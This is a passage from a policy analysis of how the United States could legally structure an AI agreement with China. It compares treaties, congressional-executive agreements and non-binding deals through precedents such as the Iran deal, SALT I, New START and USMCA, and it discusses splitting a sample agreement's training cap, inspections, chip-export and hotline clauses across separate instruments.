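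In May 2015, before the Iran nuclear deal was reached, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act covers any agreement with Iran on its nuclear program, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The president must send Congress the text and, until a review period ends, can't lift sanctions that Congress imposed. The period is normally 30 days but was 60 for the 2015 deal because the president submitted it in the summer. Congress can keep the sanctions in place by passing a joint resolution of disapproval.

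Most members of both houses opposed the Iran nuclear deal, but it took effect anyway. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The House rejected a bill to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162, but that vote had no legal effect. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He had campaigned against it, and few members of his party had ever supported it.

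The review act outlasted the deal. When Trump announced an interim agreement to end the war with Iran in June 2026, senators from both parties insisted that Congress review it, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). The next day Trump said he was willing to send it to Congress. Many lawmakers, including Republicans, said they still knew very little about it, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026).

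Congress could pass a law like the Iran act for AI that covered even a non-binding promise to cap training. The Iran act works because it delays the sanctions relief the president wants to offer, and an AI version could delay licenses for advanced chips. But if the president had promised only to talk, Congress would have little to delay.

### Who can leave each kind of agreement

A president can withdraw from a sole executive agreement or a non-binding one without anyone's approval. The power to withdraw from a treaty alone is more contested. In the nineteenth century presidents generally asked Congress or the Senate before ending a treaty, but since the 1930s they have usually acted alone. The law professor Curtis Bradley, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy in *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, considers this practice settled.

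*Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Bradley 2018) reaches the same conclusion about agreements that Congress approves by ordinary legislation. These agreements usually have exit clauses like those in treaties, and Congress has never indicated that presidents have less power to use them than to use the clauses in treaties. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees, arguing in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Koh's rule would make commitments more durable, but modern presidents haven't followed it.

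Congress may be able to forbid a president to withdraw from an agreement. The 2023 law on NATO is the first to do this for a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress can't restrict the president's power to withdraw, while earlier administrations had claimed only that presidents could act alone when Congress hadn't said otherwise. Bradley thinks Congress can limit the power by statute, and the Senate can limit it through conditions on its consent to a treaty.

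The courts might never settle whether Congress can bar the president from leaving an AI agreement. The Supreme Court has been more willing since 2012 to decide cases in which a president defies a statute on foreign affairs. But only someone with a specific, personal injury can sue, and courts have often found that members of Congress lack one. Congress might therefore have no way to enforce a ban on withdrawal in court.

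Statutory fines for violating clause A could outlast the agreement, because only Congress can repeal a statute. A company fined under the statute would have a clear injury, so courts would probably decide whether the law still applied.

Congress would probably want the fines to stop at some point, since few members would keep limiting American companies after China had abandoned the cap. If the fines stopped whenever the United States left the agreement, a president could end both the agreement and the fines by giving notice. If they stopped only when China left or seriously violated the agreement, a president who disliked the cap would have to ask Congress to repeal it.

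A later president may also be able to rejoin an agreement without going back to Congress. The United States joined the International Labor Organization in 1934 with approval from Congress, left in 1977, and returned in 1980 on the president's decision alone. According to Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties*, no president has rejoined an Article II treaty this way. This might be a small advantage of ordinary legislation, though there are few precedents.

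### Why the Senate delays treaties it favors

A treaty can stall even when enough senators support it to approve it. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate in 1994, and at times more than two thirds of senators have supported it, but the Senate has never approved it. Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015) argues that senators often have better uses for their time. A few opponents can force days of debate on a treaty, and party leaders would rather spend that time on domestic bills that voters notice.

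The test covered 352 treaties that the United States had signed with groups of countries. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average to approve a treaty. About a quarter of the 352 never completed the process.

Presidents were slower to send treaties when their own party held more seats in Congress. This makes sense if presidents use friendly majorities to pass domestic laws first, though it seems odd if votes are the main obstacle. The Senate was about 40 percent slower to approve treaties outside presidential election years. It also took about 40 percent longer when a treaty required new legislation, and this delay grew when the president's party was stronger.

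Clause A would need new legislation, so as a treaty it would face this delay. But an AI treaty might get the Senate's attention more easily than most. A State Department official told Kelley and Pevehouse that "Treaties don't have a constituency," whereas a cap on training would involve voters worried about AI on one side and technology companies on the other. Senators might still reject it because of the lobbying.

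### The cases side by side

The table compares nine agreements and commitments from all the frames.

| Agreement and frame | Route | Main committees | Vote | Time to take effect | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, arms control | Joint resolution | Foreign Relations; House Foreign Affairs | 88–2; 329–7 | 4 months | Expired after 5 years |
| New START, arms control | Article II treaty | Foreign Relations | 71–26 | 10 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
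| Iran deal, security | Non-binding, with review by Congress | Foreign Relations; House Foreign Affairs | No vote in favor | 6 months | President Trump left in 2018 |
| USMCA, trade | Ordinary legislation under fast track | Finance; Ways and Means | 89–10; 385–41 | 19 months | Still in force; faces joint reviews |
| Japan digital agreement, trade | Executive agreement | None | None | 3 months | Uncertain legal authority |
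| US-China science agreement, science | Executive agreement | None | None | Immediate in 1979 | Lapsed in 2024; now narrower |
| Technology deal with Britain, science | Non-binding | None | None | Depended on trade talks | United States suspended it within 3 months |
| 1985 nuclear agreement with China, civil nuclear | Section 123 | Foreign Relations; House Foreign Affairs | Both houses approved it with conditions | 12 years before trade could begin | Congress suspended cooperation after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown |
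| 2026 AI commitments with China, mixed | Non-binding | None | None | Immediate | No public plan for staffing the incident channel |

American presidents abandoned or suspended the Iran and British deals, neither of which had won a vote in Congress. No president withdrew from the agreements in the table that Congress or the Senate had approved. A big vote may discourage withdrawal for a while, but it doesn't prevent it. Presidents left the ABM Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, both of which had overwhelming support in the Senate.

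The frame is a poor predictor of how quickly an agreement moves. Within arms control, SALT I took four months and New START took ten. Within trade, the Japanese agreement took three months and the USMCA took nineteen. The faster agreement in each pair needed less from Congress or from the other governments. A vote in Congress also does not guarantee that cooperation will start promptly, as the nuclear agreement with China shows.

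### The four clauses under each frame

Each clause of the sample agreement raises different legal problems, as the next table shows. "New law" means Congress would have to pass legislation before the government could fully carry out the clause.

| Clause | Arms control | Trade | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: training cap | Best fit for limits on military AI; new law for companies | Poor fit; new law | Poor fit; new law |
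| B: inspections | Good fit; new law for private sites | Fits as a condition of buying chips; new law for American sites | Poor fit beyond voluntary testing; new law |
| C: chip exports | Partial fit; mostly existing law | Good fit; mostly existing law | Poor fit; mostly existing law |
| D: research and hotline | Hotline fits; existing authority | Poor fit; existing authority | Good fit; existing authority, within spending limits |

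The choice of frame barely changes the need for new law. Congress has to legislate on clauses A and B under every frame because they impose duties on private companies. For clause C, the president can mostly use existing export law, unless Congress enacts the pending ban on selling the best chips to China. A conditional system like the one for nuclear exports would also need a new statute.

A president who called clause A a science agreement would still need the same statute, and would also have to explain why a science agreement fined companies. The arms control label fits clause A better, but it brings a further requirement. If the cap significantly limited the military's own AI, the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act would require a treaty or new legislation for the promise itself.

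### Splitting the agreement

No frame fits all four clauses, so negotiators could divide them among several instruments. Congress or the Senate would approve the cap and the inspections. The Commerce Department would carry out the chip terms under export control law, and the president would sign an executive agreement on research and the hotline.

The United States has used mixed designs before. In 1972 President Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the freeze on offensive missiles to both houses of Congress. The Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, an effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, combines a non-binding pledge with binding agreements that let the United States board other countries' ships. The pledge grew quickly. Ladha counts 97 countries that had joined it by 2010, but only eleven that had signed boarding agreements. Those agreements covered places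 that mattered most for shipping.

For clause A, ordinary legislation has a practical advantage over a treaty. After the Senate approved a treaty, both houses would still have to pass a separate law to bind companies. A single bill could both approve the agreement and set the fines, so supporters would need to win only one set of votes.

The bill could also provide for changes to the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for training thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One proposal has governments review the threshold every year, while other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. Congress could hardly vote that often, but it could let an agency change the cap within set limits. The European Union's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office update the Act's threshold, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave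 a similar job to the Commerce Secretary.

Splitting the agreement would let the hotline and some research begin while Congress debated the cap. It would also give each committee a part it understands. Senators who oppose joint research with China could vote for inspections without endorsing the research, and a spending ban on the research wouldn't cancel the inspections.

The main danger is that one part takes effect and another fails. If the president approved chip sales to China under clause C and Congress then rejected the cap, China would get the chips without accepting the limit. Clause C should therefore take effect only after clauses A and B do. Clause D could start on its own, because an incident hotline is useful even without a cap.

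Linking the clauses makes splitting them less useful, because opponents could stop the chip sales by defeating the cap. That drawback is probably worth accepting. A president who wanted to reward China for early progress could first approve a small number of weaker chips, if export law allowed it.

Members of Congress might also see splitting an agreement into parts as a way to bypass them. In 2023, Congress responded to a trade agreement with Taiwan by declaring that the president couldn't make binding trade agreements without its approval. The Iran review act was an earlier response to the same worry. To reduce suspicion, a president could give Congress the texts of all the parts together and explain the legal authority for each. Opponents could then attack the whole package, but they would probably find out about the connections between the parts anyway.

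Splitting the agreement would make some parts easier to undo than others. A later president could quickly close the hotline or change chip licensing, while repealing the fines would take an act of Congress. China might worry about losing its chip supply while still being bound by the cap. Negotiators could let either country leave the cap if the other stopped carrying out the chip terms, but this would make the cap easier to escape.

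### Does politics decide the legal form?

This comparison assumes that the frame influences an agreement's legal form. Ladha argues that domestic politics largely decides the form of an arms control agreement, because presidents count the likely votes and choose a form that can pass. If that is right, officials may pick a frame afterward to justify the choice, and debating which frame is best would accomplish little.

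The Iran deal fits this view well. It limited a nuclear program and included detailed inspections, so it looked suited to a treaty. But Republicans controlled the Senate and most of them opposed it, and the Obama administration made it non-binding. The 2026 AI talks also fit in part. Treasury Secretary Bessent led them because he was already negotiating with China on trade, and nobody had to decide first that AI was a trade issue.

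SALT I is a weaker example than it seems. Ladha, citing an article by Benjamin Loeb, says the Nixon administration avoided a treaty because Senator Henry Jackson's opposition might have cost it the two-thirds vote. The fear may have been real, but the agreement passed the Senate 88 to 2, the same margin as the ABM Treaty. Jackson had won an amendment by then, so the vote doesn't show how a treaty would have done without that amendment. Another possible reason for not using a treaty is that the missile freeze had a shorter term than the ABM Treaty.

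New START counts against the theory. In 2010 Democrats controlled both houses, and ordinary legislation would have required fewer Republican votes in the Senate than a treaty. President Obama still chose a treaty and made expensive concessions to get it approved. Ladha suggests that the administration underestimated the opposition, but also argues that such intrusive inspections required a treaty, which would mean that politics did not determine the form. But the 1961 act would have allowed ordinary legislation, so habit and the Senate's expectations probably mattered more than any legal requirement.

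The two trade agreements of 2019 offer a cleaner comparison because they involved the same administration and Congress, and the USMCA's digital chapter covered many of the same subjects as the digital agreement with Japan. Congress voted on the USMCA but not on the Japanese agreement. The clearest difference between the two is that the USMCA required changes to American law and the Japanese agreement apparently didn't.

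Broader evidence also suggests that habit and law limit the president's choice of legal form. Kelley and Pevehouse report that officials usually choose the form when negotiations start and don't change it later to improve the agreement's chances. In Nyarko's data, 94 percent of extradition agreements were treaties, compared with only 1 percent of defense agreements. The importance of the subject can't explain that difference. Lawyers have long doubted whether an executive agreement is enough to hand a person over to another country, which probably explains much of the extradition figure.

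Prominent agreements may be less predictable because senators pay more attention to them. Swaine notes that senators, rather than Moscow, insisted on treaties for SALT II in 1979 and for the nuclear agreement with Russia in 2002. Their insistence was political, but the arms control frame helped them because they could point to a long practice of submitting nuclear arms limits to the Senate. If a president called clause A arms control, senators could make the same argument about AI.

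Politics therefore seems to influence the choice most when several routes are lawful and the agreement is controversial, but it can't remove the need for legislation on clauses A and B. Politics may also affect an agreement's chances more than the frame does. Joe Cirincione, an arms control analyst whom Ladha cites, found that arms control agreements have done best under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, so that combination will begin in January 2027. The pattern rests on a small number of agreements, mostly from a less polarized time, but it gives supporters of an AI agreement some reason to act before the 2028 election.
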